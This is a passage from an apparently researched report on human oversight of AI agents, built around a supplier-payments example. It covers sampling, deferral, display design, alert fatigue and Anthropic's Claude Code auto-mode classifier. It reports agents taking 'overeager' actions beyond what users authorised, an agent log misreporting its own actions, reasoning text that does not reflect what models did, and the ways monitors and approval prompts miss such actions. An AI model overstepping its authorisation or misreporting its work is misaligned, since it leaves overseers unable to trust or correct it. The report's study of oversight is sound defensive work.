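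The 2025 draft of the guidelines also counted the degree of human oversight when grading risk, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. This is reasonable if the oversight works, but an institution could give a system a lower risk grade because an operator approves its actions, without having measured how many errors the operator catches. According to a summary on the legal site Mondaq, the draft called for human oversight to account for automation bias and decision fatigue, which partly addresses this problem.

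### Checking a random sample of the rest

SAFR's four outcomes don't include a random check, but a bank could create one by flagging a fixed share of payments at random. The payments company needs a similar check because the expected-cost rule depends on p, which is unknown for payments that nobody looks at.

The company cannot estimate the error rate from the large payments that the operator approves, since those may go to different suppliers and go wrong in different ways. It cannot rely on complaints either, because a supplier who is paid too much may not report it.

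In her three spare hours, the operator can check 60 of the 900 small payments, which software picks at random. These checks cost $120 a day and prevent at most 60 × $1.40 = $84 in losses, so the rule alone would not justify them. They also let the company estimate its error rate, at a net cost of at least $36 a day.

Sampling reveals the error rate slowly. At an error rate of 1%, a sample of 60 contains no errors on 55% of days, so a day without errors means very little. In 20 working days she checks 1,200 payments, of which about 12 are wrong. If she detects 70% of errors, she will find eight or nine, and the company has to divide the observed rate by 0.7 to estimate the true one. The company would do better to check sampled payments more thoroughly than others, perhaps with a second person, so that this correction is small. Even if the checks catch every error, chance leaves a range of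 roughly 0.4% to 1.6% around an estimate of 1%.

That is precise enough to detect a serious change. If an update to the agent triples the error rate to 3%, a week's 300 checks will contain about nine errors instead of three. The threshold for checking then falls from $286 to about $95, which makes many of the small payments worth approving one by one. Without the sample, the company would keep using a threshold based on last year's error rate.

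The selection has to be random. An operator who picks the payments that look odd will find more errors per hour, but she will learn nothing about the payments that look normal. Random selection also makes fraud harder. If a person checks only large payments, a fraudster who learns this can avoid the check by sending small false invoices, whereas a random sample can include payments of any size.

### Letting the system ask for help

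Sorting by tier treats all small payments alike, although some are far more likely to be wrong than others. With *deferral*, the system estimates how likely it is to be wrong in each case and hands the doubtful ones to a person.

In a simple version, the agent gives each proposed payment a score for the chance of an error. The company compares past scores with actual outcomes and corrects the scores if necessary. It then applies the expected-cost rule to each payment, using that payment's own p. For an error that would cost $200, with d at 0.7 and c at $2, the agent should defer whenever the chance of error exceeds 2 ÷ (0.7 × 200), or about 1.4%.

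Suppose that 45 of the 900 small payments come from smudged or handwritten invoices, and that one in ten of these is wrong. Checking one of them is worth 0.1 × 0.7 × $200 = $14, while checking an average small payment is worth less than $2. If the 900 payments contain nine errors, these 45 contain half of them, and the operator can check all 45 in two and a quarter hours. That would leave her time for only 15 random checks, so the company has to decide how much precision in its estimate of p to give up for these targeted checks.

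All this depends on *calibration*. A system is calibrated if about 2% of the payments it gives a 2% chance of error are wrong, and likewise for other scores. If payments that the agent scores at 0.5% go wrong 5% of the time, checking them is worth $7 each, yet the agent sends them without asking. Calibration can also hold on average but fail for one group, such as invoices in a language the agent reads badly, and it can disappear when the agent or the company's suppliers change. The company therefore still needs the random sample to test the scores.

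Deferral also helps only if the operator can do better than the agent on the cases she receives. If an invoice is too smudged for the agent to read, the operator may not be able to read it either, and she would need time to ring the supplier.

The most serious weakness of checking only the actions an agent rates as likely errors is that it misses confident errors. If a fraudster swaps the account number on an invoice, the agent may read the new number perfectly and give the payment a very low chance of error. The score does not measure whether the invoice was altered, so the operator never sees the wrong payment.

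### The Swedish breast-screening trial

A large Swedish trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), tested a cautious form of deferral. Two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram, and according to Lund University's account of the trial, such specialists are in short supply. In the trial, one radiologist still read every mammogram, and a second read only those that an AI system gave a risk score of 10 on a scale of 1 to 10. The system also marked suspicious areas on the images.

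*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the main result of a randomized trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers assigned 105,934 women at random to AI-supported screening or to the standard two readers.

The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% with AI support. If workload means the number of readings, about 12% of examinations got a second reader. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without, an increase of 29%. For an early safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, *Augmentation or erosion* gives detection rates of 6.1 per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance,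 and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

A screening scheme can find more cancers overall and still miss more of the dangerous ones, so Gommers and colleagues counted *interval cancers*, which screening did not detect and which doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The rate was 12% lower with AI support, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the scheme as no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and the result narrowly met that test. Because the confidence interval includes both a decrease and an increase, the result does not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers.

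Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, corresponds to d for the whole screening programme. It was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference. The gain appeared for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to where they began. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

The Swedish programme removed almost half of the readings without a measurable loss. This result is strong evidence for selective checking, but the trial tested the scores and the marks on the images together. Removing a second reader cannot by itself find more cancers, so the marks probably account for much of the gain in detection. Radiologists may also have looked harder at examinations with high scores. A company that copied only the sorting should not expect its detection rate to rise.

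Confident errors are a problem here too. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared an older and a newer version of a commercial system on past mammograms. Among cancers that radiologists had found at screening, the share given the top score of 10 rose from 87.1% to 93.5% with the newer version. Among interval cancers, the share barely changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%. Under the Swedish rule, only one radiologist would have read the mammograms of more than half of the women with interval cancers.

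A second reader could not have caught all of those. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists look again at the screening images of 119 interval cancers in Switzerland, and the radiologists found visible signs in only 37. The comparison of versions still matters to anyone testing a deferral system, because the update looked like a clear improvement on the cancers that people had already found but made no difference on those they had missed. If the payments company judges its agent's scores only by the errors its operator caught, it will overrate them in the same way.

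Other researchers have used AI to add a check instead of removing one. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score exceeded a set limit, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This saves no reading time, but it can catch a case that both radiologists were confident about and got wrong. The payments company could similarly use a separate program to compare each account number with the supplier's payment history and pause the payment if they don't match, however sure the agent is.

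## What operators need to see

The operator who approved the fraudster's invoice in "Levels of supervision and how people move between them" did the check correctly, but her screen didn't show that the agent had changed the supplier's account number that morning because of an email. *Visibility* is the information about a system's state, actions and limits that reaches the operator in usable form. The date of the change was in the company's database, but she had no visibility of it.

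### Starting from the operator's decisions

A company does better to design the operator's screen around what she has to decide than around whatever data the agent produces. She can approve a payment, refuse it, investigate further or stop the agent. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) lists four things operators should be able to ask: why the system did one thing and not another, when it succeeds or fails, when to trust it, and how to correct its errors. For the payments operator, these become six more practical questions.

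| Question | Decision that depends on it | What the payments operator should see |
|---|---|---|
| What is the agent doing? | Whether this payment needs attention now | Supplier, amount, account number, and whether the payment is waiting, on hold or sent |
| Why? | Whether to approve | The invoice, the matching order and the source of the account number |
| What will it do next? | Whether to stop more than this one payment | Other payments queued for the same account |
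| How sure is it? | How thoroughly to check | The agent's estimated chance of error, and how often payments with that score have been wrong |
| Is it outside the conditions the company tested? | Whether to rely on that estimate at all | A warning that the tests included no invoices in this language, currency or format |
| What can she still undo? | Whether to act now or investigate first | When the payment leaves, and whether the bank can recall it afterwards |

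Operators need to know whether a case falls within the tested conditions to interpret the agent's confidence score. Suppose the company calibrated the scores on English and German invoices, and the agent gives a Polish invoice a 0.5% chance of error. Nobody knows how often the agent is wrong about Polish invoices with that score. Separate software should warn the operator that the invoice is outside the tested conditions, because the agent may misread an unfamiliar invoice without detecting anything unusual.

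The operator needs to see when a payment will leave, so that she knows how long she has to ring the supplier. Once it has left, she should ring the bank instead. The button that stops a payment should be next to the information that might lead her to stop it.

The main screen can omit anything that wouldn't change the operator's decisions. For example, how long the agent spent reading each invoice may interest an engineer but doesn't help the operator.

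### The agent-transparency model

Much of the research on what to show operators uses a model that Chen and colleagues published at the US Army Research Laboratory in 2014. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) quotes their definition of *agent transparency*, which is roughly how well an interface helps an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. The model has three levels, each adding to the one below, which correspond to the three parts of situation awareness (perceiving, understanding and anticipating).

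- Level 1 covers the agent's goals and intentions. The payments agent intends to pay a paper supplier $5,000 for a particular invoice.
- Level 2 adds its reasoning and the constraints it considers. It matched the invoice to an order, took the account number from the supplier's file, and found the amount within its spending limit.
- Level 3 adds the outcome it expects. The money will leave at 2 pm and settle the invoice.

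Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested these levels on 131 undergraduates. Each student chose between two uncrewed vehicles in 200 simulated missions. The better choice depended on each vehicle's travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect it, as well as on route conditions such as rain. A program recommended a vehicle for each mission and was wrong in a quarter of them.

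In half the missions, students saw only how the program weighted the three criteria, which is roughly Level 1. In the other half, they also saw how it calculated each vehicle's scores and how it expected conditions to change them, so Levels 2 and 3 appeared together. This fuller display contained evidence of the program's mistakes. For example, if the program had overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not in the program's graph.

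| | Level 1 | Levels 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload, rated from 1 to 10 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

Since three quarters of the advice was correct, students chose the right vehicle about 82.5% of the time with Level 1 and 86.5% with all three. They had managed about 83% in practice missions without any advice, so the recommendations seem to have helped little until the students could see the reasoning. (They also had more practice by then, which makes the comparison rough.)

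Nearly all the gain came from accepting correct advice more often. The rate of rejecting wrong advice, which corresponds to the payments operator's detection rate, rose only slightly, and the rise was not statistically significant. If the result carried over to her work, a fuller display would make her faster and less likely to block good payments, but about as many bad ones would get through. One important difference from the study's task is that only 1% of her payments are wrong.

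*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern after pooling six of the group's experiments with the same kind of task. With more information, people accepted more correct advice, decided faster, and reported less workload and more trust. They also became more inclined to agree with the program and did not reject more of its wrong advice.

Transparency may improve operators' situation awareness. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* reviewed 17 studies, nine of which measured situation awareness. In those nine, it either improved with transparency or did not change.

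### Explanations that make wrong answers convincing

Language models make this harder, because they can write a fluent explanation for a wrong answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports an experiment in which high-school graduates judged a model's answers to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but mostly could not solve the problems. Each judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. There were five groups of 25 participants, and each group saw different material alongside the answers.

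| What the group saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, full written reasoning raised acceptance of correct answers by about 15 percentage points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. A one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four points, and a two-sided argument lowered it by about seven. Each percentage rests on only about 100 judgments, so chance could account for differences of four or seven points. The results therefore support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that written reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept answers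 whether or not they are correct.

An operator's approval of an explanation is weak evidence that it helps her catch errors. When the participants found the full reasoning helpful for understanding how the model reached its answer, they accepted 87% of the answers, and 44% of the accepted answers were wrong. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 36% and judged more accurately overall.

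AI agents pose a further problem because they produce long lists of steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each with Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks on the web. In one task, the agent had to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer, even though people could watch the agent and correct it. Participants found the step-by-step record long and repetitive and missed small errors that changed the result.

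The researchers then designed a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions and linked each to the evidence. A green tick marked a requirement the agent had met, a red cross marked one the evidence contradicted, and a yellow question mark marked one whose status was unknown. In the last study, each participant judged four finished results with the old display and four with the new one, and half the results were wrong.

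Accuracy was 73% with the old display and 77% with the new one, a difference of two judgments out of 48. The reported averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong results with each display. But they were more confident about those 11 with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. The green ticks may have contributed, because the display ticked a requirement whenever the agent had recorded it as met, even if the agent was wrong.

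People found errors faster with the new display, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271, but they took about 210 seconds to accept a correct result with either display. Since 99% of the payments operator's work is on correct payments, a display with the same effect would save her almost no time.

The errors that matter most to the payments company are the ones that look normal. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose output was correct, visibly broken, or had hidden defects. They were often highly confident even when they missed the hidden defects. Some made only generic checks, and some saw evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it.

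Studies of AI explanations have found mixed effects. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites some in which explanations helped people use AI more efficiently and others in which some types of explanation increased over-reliance. Links to sources can reduce over-reliance, although few people open them.

The most reasonable response is to give the operator something to compare the agent's proposal with, instead of another account of it from the agent. A message such as "Account number verified" only repeats the agent's conclusion. If the screen shows the new number beside the last five the company used for this supplier, with the date and source of each change, she can see for herself that something is odd. This is not guaranteed to work, since the missing rain symbols gave students an independent clue and they still accepted more than a quarter of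 the wrong advice. The company should therefore measure her detection rate before and after changing the screen.

### Confidence labels and written reasoning

Showing how sure the system is, as a way to direct the operator's attention, made no overall difference to accuracy in the experiment with 131 students. About half of them also saw whether the program was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. The researchers had told them that these labels meant 60% and 90%, and the advice was correct at exactly those rates.

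The students did respond to the labels, rejecting 74% of wrong advice when the program was somewhat confident but only 64% when it was highly confident. The labels therefore led students to scrutinize confident errors less, and deferral misses those errors too. So a company that shows the agent's score still needs the separate check on account numbers.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Palod and colleagues cite research showing that this text does not always reflect what the model did, and that correct reasoning is only loosely related to correct answers. Operators may still mistake the text for a record of how the model reached its conclusion. The paper adds that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users a summary instead of the full text, which is even further from what the model did. In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability, meaning that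 people could rely less on a model's reasoning to detect misbehaviour.

The agent's written reasoning is still a useful partial signal. If the agent writes that it found no matching order and assumed the invoice was a repeat of last month's, the operator has a good reason to check. Software can search the reasoning for all 1,000 payments for such remarks. But their absence is weak evidence that a payment is correct, and the company should not skip another check because of it.

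### Three views of the same system

Participants in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted an overview from which they could open the details. They also wanted to see what the agent had looked for but not found, and which alternatives it had passed over. An investigator reviewing a payment months later needs more information than this. The company can meet these needs with three separate views.

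| View | When someone uses it | Fields for the payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Live summary | Continuously, to decide what needs attention | Whether the agent is running or paused; payments waiting, on hold and sent; total sent today against the daily cap. For each payment in the queue: supplier, amount, last moment to stop it, estimated chance of error, recent change of bank details, and any condition outside the tests |
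| Detail on demand | When the operator examines one payment | The original invoice beside the values the agent read; the order and delivery note; past account numbers with the date and source of each change; the rule that sent the payment to her; missing information and assumptions; the agent's written reasoning; how to reverse the payment |
| Complete record | After an error or complaint, or for an audit | Every document as it arrived; versions of the model, instructions and rules; every tool call with its time and result; values before and after each change; the bank's confirmation; what the operator's screen displayed, what she opened, and what she decided and when |

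The hardest choice is what to leave for the second view, because people often don't open it. In two experiments, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues let 73 and then 88 students decide for each mission whether to see the fuller display. It opened immediately and without penalty, but students chose it on only 39% and 43% of missions. Between a sixth and a quarter of them never opened it. Students used it more for missions they considered difficult, but not significantly more when a mistake would cost them a larger part of their bonus. Letting them choose did not improve accuracy.

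Professionals also skip details. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) mentions interviews with 17 developers who said they spot-check an agent's work and rely on rules of thumb instead of reviewing all of it.

The live summary should include any fact that should nearly always change the operator's decision, such as a recent change of bank details or the deadline for stopping the payment. The software can show the delivery note only when the operator asks for it. The summary also has to stay short enough to read, so the company must decide how unusual a payment should be before the software flags it (see "Alerts and approval requests").

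All three views should take facts from the systems where they originate. In the first study with the web agent, one participant had the agent order a pizza and side dishes. The agent's log listed three items added to the basket, and the participant believed the log, but the basket on the website contained only two. A "payment sent" status should likewise come from the bank's confirmation, not the agent's report. The company should also keep the complete record where the agent cannot alter it.

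The record needs to include what the operator saw as well as what the agent did. Suppose the screen cut off the last four digits of a long account number. Investigators who looked only at the stored data would find the full number and might blame the operator for missing a difference she never had a chance to see.

### Systems that people can diagnose on demand

Software teams have the same difficulty with AI-written code, because there is too much of it to read line by line. For *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, Stolze and Strässle (2026) interviewed five practitioners about how they cope. The practitioners' teams had written down more of their rules in advance, used automated tests to enforce them, and left people to make the judgments that the tests could not.

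One interviewee described a goal called *operational explainability*. People must be able to diagnose the system and reconstruct what happened when they need to, but nobody has to understand every line at all times. Logs, diagrams and other overviews make this possible. The evidence for the idea is thin because it comes from one interviewee, who is also a co-author of the study, though the researchers settled their themes before he joined as an author. Nobody has yet tested whether teams that follow the idea find faults sooner.

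Another interviewee, a manager, could no longer change parts of a system because he couldn't trace why they were the way they were. In one of his projects, AI-generated changes accumulated for months without enough review, and the team had to discard and rebuild a substantial feature.

How much people must understand in advance depends on how much harm a failure would do. Another interviewee said that a short-lived prototype may need no line-by-line understanding, while moving a database requires someone to understand every statement. For the payments agent, someone should understand every line of the rules that decide which payments go out without approval, but the code that formats a weekly report may not need that scrutiny.

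The payments company can test whether it meets the standard. Once a month, someone who was not involved picks an old payment at random and tries to find out which document the account number came from, which version of the agent read it, which rule applied and who approved the payment. If that takes two days, or the trail ends at an overwritten file, the company has found a problem with its records before a real investigation depends on them.

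### Logging duties in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes part of the complete record a legal requirement for high-risk systems. Article 12 requires that these systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify when a system may present a risk or has been substantially modified. They must also support monitoring by the *provider*, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and by the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it.

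The EU AI Act leaves most of the contents of logs open, but it is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Logs for these systems must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the identities of the people who verified the result.

Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26 requires deployers, to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep them as part of the records that financial-services law already requires. Under Article 13, the provider's instructions must describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs.

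An agent that pays suppliers is probably not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but six months would be too short a time to keep its logs anyway. If the agent overpays a supplier in January and the annual audit finds the error the following January, a company that deletes logs after six months will have deleted the evidence in July.

A complete log alone gives the operator little visibility. If the agent makes 20 tool calls for each payment, the log grows by 20,000 entries a day, and reading them at one second each would take more than five and a half hours. The fraud would appear as two ordinary entries, a change to a supplier's file at 9:12 and a payment to that supplier at 15:40. Neither looks wrong alone, so to notice the fraud, a reader would have to remember the first entry among thousands of others when she reached the second.

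Software can easily connect a log entry for an account change with one for a later payment to that account, if someone has told it to look for payments to recently changed accounts. It can then use the log to produce a warning that shows the operator the connection.

### Who can see what

Several organisations may share responsibility for one AI system, and each sees a different part of it. If the payments company built its agent on a language model from an outside developer, the division would typically look like this.

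| Who | What they can see | What they usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | Today's payments and the evidence for each | Slow changes in the error rate; changes to the model |
| The company's engineers | The complete record, error rates, and versions of their own software | The model's training; similar errors at other customers |
| The model developer | Requests to the model and its replies, as far as contracts and privacy rules allow; patterns across customers | The supplier's file, the bank's confirmation, and whether a person really checked the payment |
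| Auditors | Documents, samples from the record and reports of errors | Payments as they happen |

Gaube and colleagues suggest that a compliance officer could monitor communication between front-line operators and developers. That would be a sensible job for someone at the payments company.

The model developer sees less of an agent's work than outsiders may assume. When Anthropic studied agents that its customers had built, it analysed single tool calls and could not reconstruct the longer sequences they belonged to. From a single call, a developer might see that an agent sent $5,000 to an account, but not that the account number came from a fraudulent email or that the operator approved the payment in four seconds. The payments company therefore cannot rely on the developer's monitoring to catch its wrong payments.

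The company itself needs to know when the developer changes the model. Otherwise, if the developer updates it on Tuesday night and errors triple on Wednesday, the company may spend days looking for the cause in its own software. Its contract should require advance notice of model changes and a version number with every reply, which the agent can copy into the complete record. The company also needs a named contact at the developer for reporting errors, since an error that looks like an isolated case to one customer may be affecting many others.

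## Alerts and approval requests

Software that picks out suspicious payments would save the operator from reading all 1,000, but it would also pick out some correct ones. An *alert* flags something for her to check but, unlike an approval request, does not make the agent wait. She will soon learn how often her alerts and requests turn out to matter.

### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose the company installs a detector that flags 90% of wrong payments and 5% of correct ones. On an average day, it flags nine of the ten wrong payments and 49.5 of the 990 correct ones. The operator gets about 58 alerts, of which 15% are for wrong payments. This share is the detector's *precision*.

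If *p* is the share of payments that are wrong, *s* the share of wrong payments that the detector flags, and *f* the share of correct payments that it flags, then

precision = (p × s) ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Correct payments outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1, so the false-alarm rate f affects precision much more than the detection rate s does. A detector that flagged all ten wrong payments would raise precision to only 17%. Cutting f to 0.5% instead would raise it to 65%.

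| | 5% of correct payments flagged | 0.5% of correct payments flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts a day | 9 | 9 |
| False alerts a day | 49.5 | 5 |
| Precision | 15% | 65% |
| Time to check them all, at three minutes each | 2 hours 55 minutes | 42 minutes |

Precision also falls as the agent improves. If the agent made five errors a day instead of ten, the first detector would produce about 54 alerts, and only 8% would be real.

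An alert with low precision can still be worth checking. Under the expected-cost rule, a three-minute check of an alert that is real 15% of the time is worthwhile if an error would cost more than about $19, compared with $286 for a payment picked at random. But the 100 large payments already take up five of the operator's eight hours. Checking 58 alerts would fill nearly all of the other three, leaving almost no time for the random checks that the company uses to estimate its error rate, unless some of the alerts concern large payments that she is checking anyway. With 14 alerts, she could still do 46 random checks.

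### How people learn to ignore alerts

At 15% precision, an operator who dismisses every alert without reading it is right 85% of the time. Most of her dismissals have no bad consequences, so she has little reason to start reading. Asking her to approve every payment is worse, because the requests are equivalent to alerts with 1% precision.

An experiment suggests that people using coding agents often approve dangerous commands. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid professional testers used the agent in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

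The decline is consistent with people no longer reading requests after many harmless ones, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. The testers also had little to lose, since the code was not their own. The 17% is arguably more worrying than the 5%, because most testers approved the dangerous command even before they had much time to tire, and sending fewer requests would not have fixed that.

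*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 about the requests they get from agents. Of those surveyed, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate because it is self-reported. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests started to look alike.

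Of those surveyed, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they look harder at unexpected requests. This is a sensible way to divide attention as long as dangerous requests look dangerous, which the fraudster's invoice did not.

### Alarm management in process plants

Refineries and chemical plants had this problem decades before AI agents did. On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a case summary by Britain's workplace-safety regulator, lists several causes. A control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, the screens gave no overview of the process, and staff tried to keep the unit running instead of shutting it down. The large number of alarms during the emergency also made the operators'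 response less effective.

A summary by the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) draws two lessons about alarms. A plant should have no more alarms than its operator can effectively monitor. It should also have a critical high-level alarm on the drum that collects liquid before the flare, so that someone removes the liquid before the drum overflows. The two lessons are compatible because an operator is more likely to notice the drum alarm if there are fewer alarms about things that can wait.

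The best-known guide to the subject is EEMUA's *Alarm systems* (2024), usually called EEMUA 191. EEMUA, an association of companies that run industrial sites, first published it in 1999 and replaced the 2013 edition with a fourth in November 2024. According to PWE's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024), the new edition adds material on remote sites. The standards ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 cover the same subject, and EEMUA describes both as aligned with its guide.

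All three set benchmarks for how many alarms an operator receives on average, how often alarms come in floods, and what share of alarms has each priority. The first benchmark is set per operator, because her capacity stays the same however many machines she watches. If the payments company gave its operator a second agent to supervise, that agent's alerts would count towards the same total.

The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) says that meeting the EEMUA 191 benchmarks may mean cutting alarms to about a tenth, and that organisations struggle to do this without leaving operators less aware of what the plant is doing. Engineers call this work *alarm rationalisation*. It has four steps, which the payments company could also follow.

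| Step | What the company decides | Example from the payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Justify | What the operator should do about the alert. If there is nothing to do, the event belongs in the log | "Invoice took 40 seconds to read" goes to the log. "Account number changed today" stays, because she can phone the supplier |
| Prioritise | How serious the harm would be and how soon she must act | A payment to a new account that leaves in ten minutes comes before a possible duplicate to a regular supplier |
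| Group | Which alerts share a cause | A supplier changes its invoice layout, and 30 alerts become one |
| Retire | Which alerts no longer lead to any action | A warning about a currency that the agent has since learned to read |

IChemE's lessons include documenting the operator's response to each alarm. If an engineer cannot write down a response, the alarm should be removed.

Prioritising tends to fail because each engineer thinks their own alarm is important. In a dissertation, Hills compared a company's alarms with the standards and found that the share marked high priority averaged five to six times the limit. An operator who sees "high priority" that often can't use it to decide what to do first. A fixed quota works better than a definition because anyone who wants to mark another alert urgent must downgrade one. Hills also found that a few alarms that sound constantly can distort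 the statistics for the whole system, so a company should repair or remove those before it measures anything else.

The alerts to retire are those that go off often and that the operator always dismisses, but only after someone has checked that the dismissals were right. An alert that has never gone off is worth keeping, because it takes none of the operator's attention and may be the only warning of a rare disaster.

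These steps carry over to AI quite well, with two differences. A plant alarm usually compares a measurement, such as pressure, with a fixed limit. A detector that looks for wrong payments estimates how likely an error is, and its precision can change after an update to the agent or when the company takes on new suppliers. So the company would have to repeat the review more often than a plant does. An AI agent can also fail without producing an unusual reading. The detector misses one wrong payment a day, and more work on the alerts it does raise will not reveal that payment.

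Operators can be flooded with alerts even when every alert is genuine. If an update makes the agent misread decimal commas and 300 payments are wrong by lunchtime, a detector with no false alarms will still send 300 alerts. The operator needs only one alert, with a button that pauses the agent.

### Why a 93% acceptance rate proves little

Most of the recent evidence about approval requests comes from coding agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of the agent's permission prompts, and describes *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic put the acceptance rate at 97%.

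One can't infer much about an operator's attention from either number without knowing how many requests deserved approval. At the payments company, a perfect operator would approve 99% of payments, only one percentage point less than an operator who never reads anything and approves them all. One who catches 70% of the errors would approve 99.3%. An operator could also approve 93% by rejecting 70 of 1,000 payments at random, but on average she would stop fewer than one of the ten wrong ones.

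The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret. Claude Code may have proposed fewer bad actions, or users may have been reading less.

Other behaviour is more mixed. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time, so they are still exercising judgement, though many of these rejections are probably requests for a different approach rather than objections to something dangerous. Anthropic found earlier that experienced users approve more automatically but also interrupt more. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) interprets this as a sign that oversight changes form with experience rather than disappearing. However, a quarter of interactive sessions now start with permission prompts switched off.

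The experiment with 1,053 testers is much stronger evidence of inattention than either acceptance rate, because the researchers knew which command the testers should have refused.

### Replacing approval requests with a classifier

Anthropic responded with *auto mode*, in which a second model decides whether each action may go ahead. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced it as a research preview in March, and in August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

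Reading a file or editing one inside the project needs no decision. Most other actions go to the classifier. Its fast first stage leans towards blocking, and its slower second stage reasons about whatever the first one flagged. The classifier gets the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but wrong justification cannot influence it. Human reviewers do read those explanations and can be swayed by them.

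Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' real sessions and on 52 real *overeager* actions, in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorised.

| | Harmless actions wrongly blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Adding the second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets through more dangerous actions. A payments detector with the first stage's rates would produce about 93 alerts a day, one in ten of them real. With both stages' rates it would produce about 12, two thirds of them real, but it would miss 1.7 wrong payments a day instead of 0.7.

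Even a false-alarm rate of 0.4% gives low precision when dangerous actions are rare enough. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, 10,000 actions would include ten dangerous ones. The classifier would block about eight of them and 40 harmless ones, so only 17% of its blocks would be right. Anthropic's design keeps most false alarms from interrupting the user. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job, and a person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The payments company could copy this by having the agent recheck a flagged invoice before alerting the operator.

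The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

Anthropic then compared the classifier with people. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands that the testers saw, or 89%. The testers had approved 800 of those 937. They stopped only six commands that auto mode allowed, so a person who is barely reading adds almost nothing as a second check.

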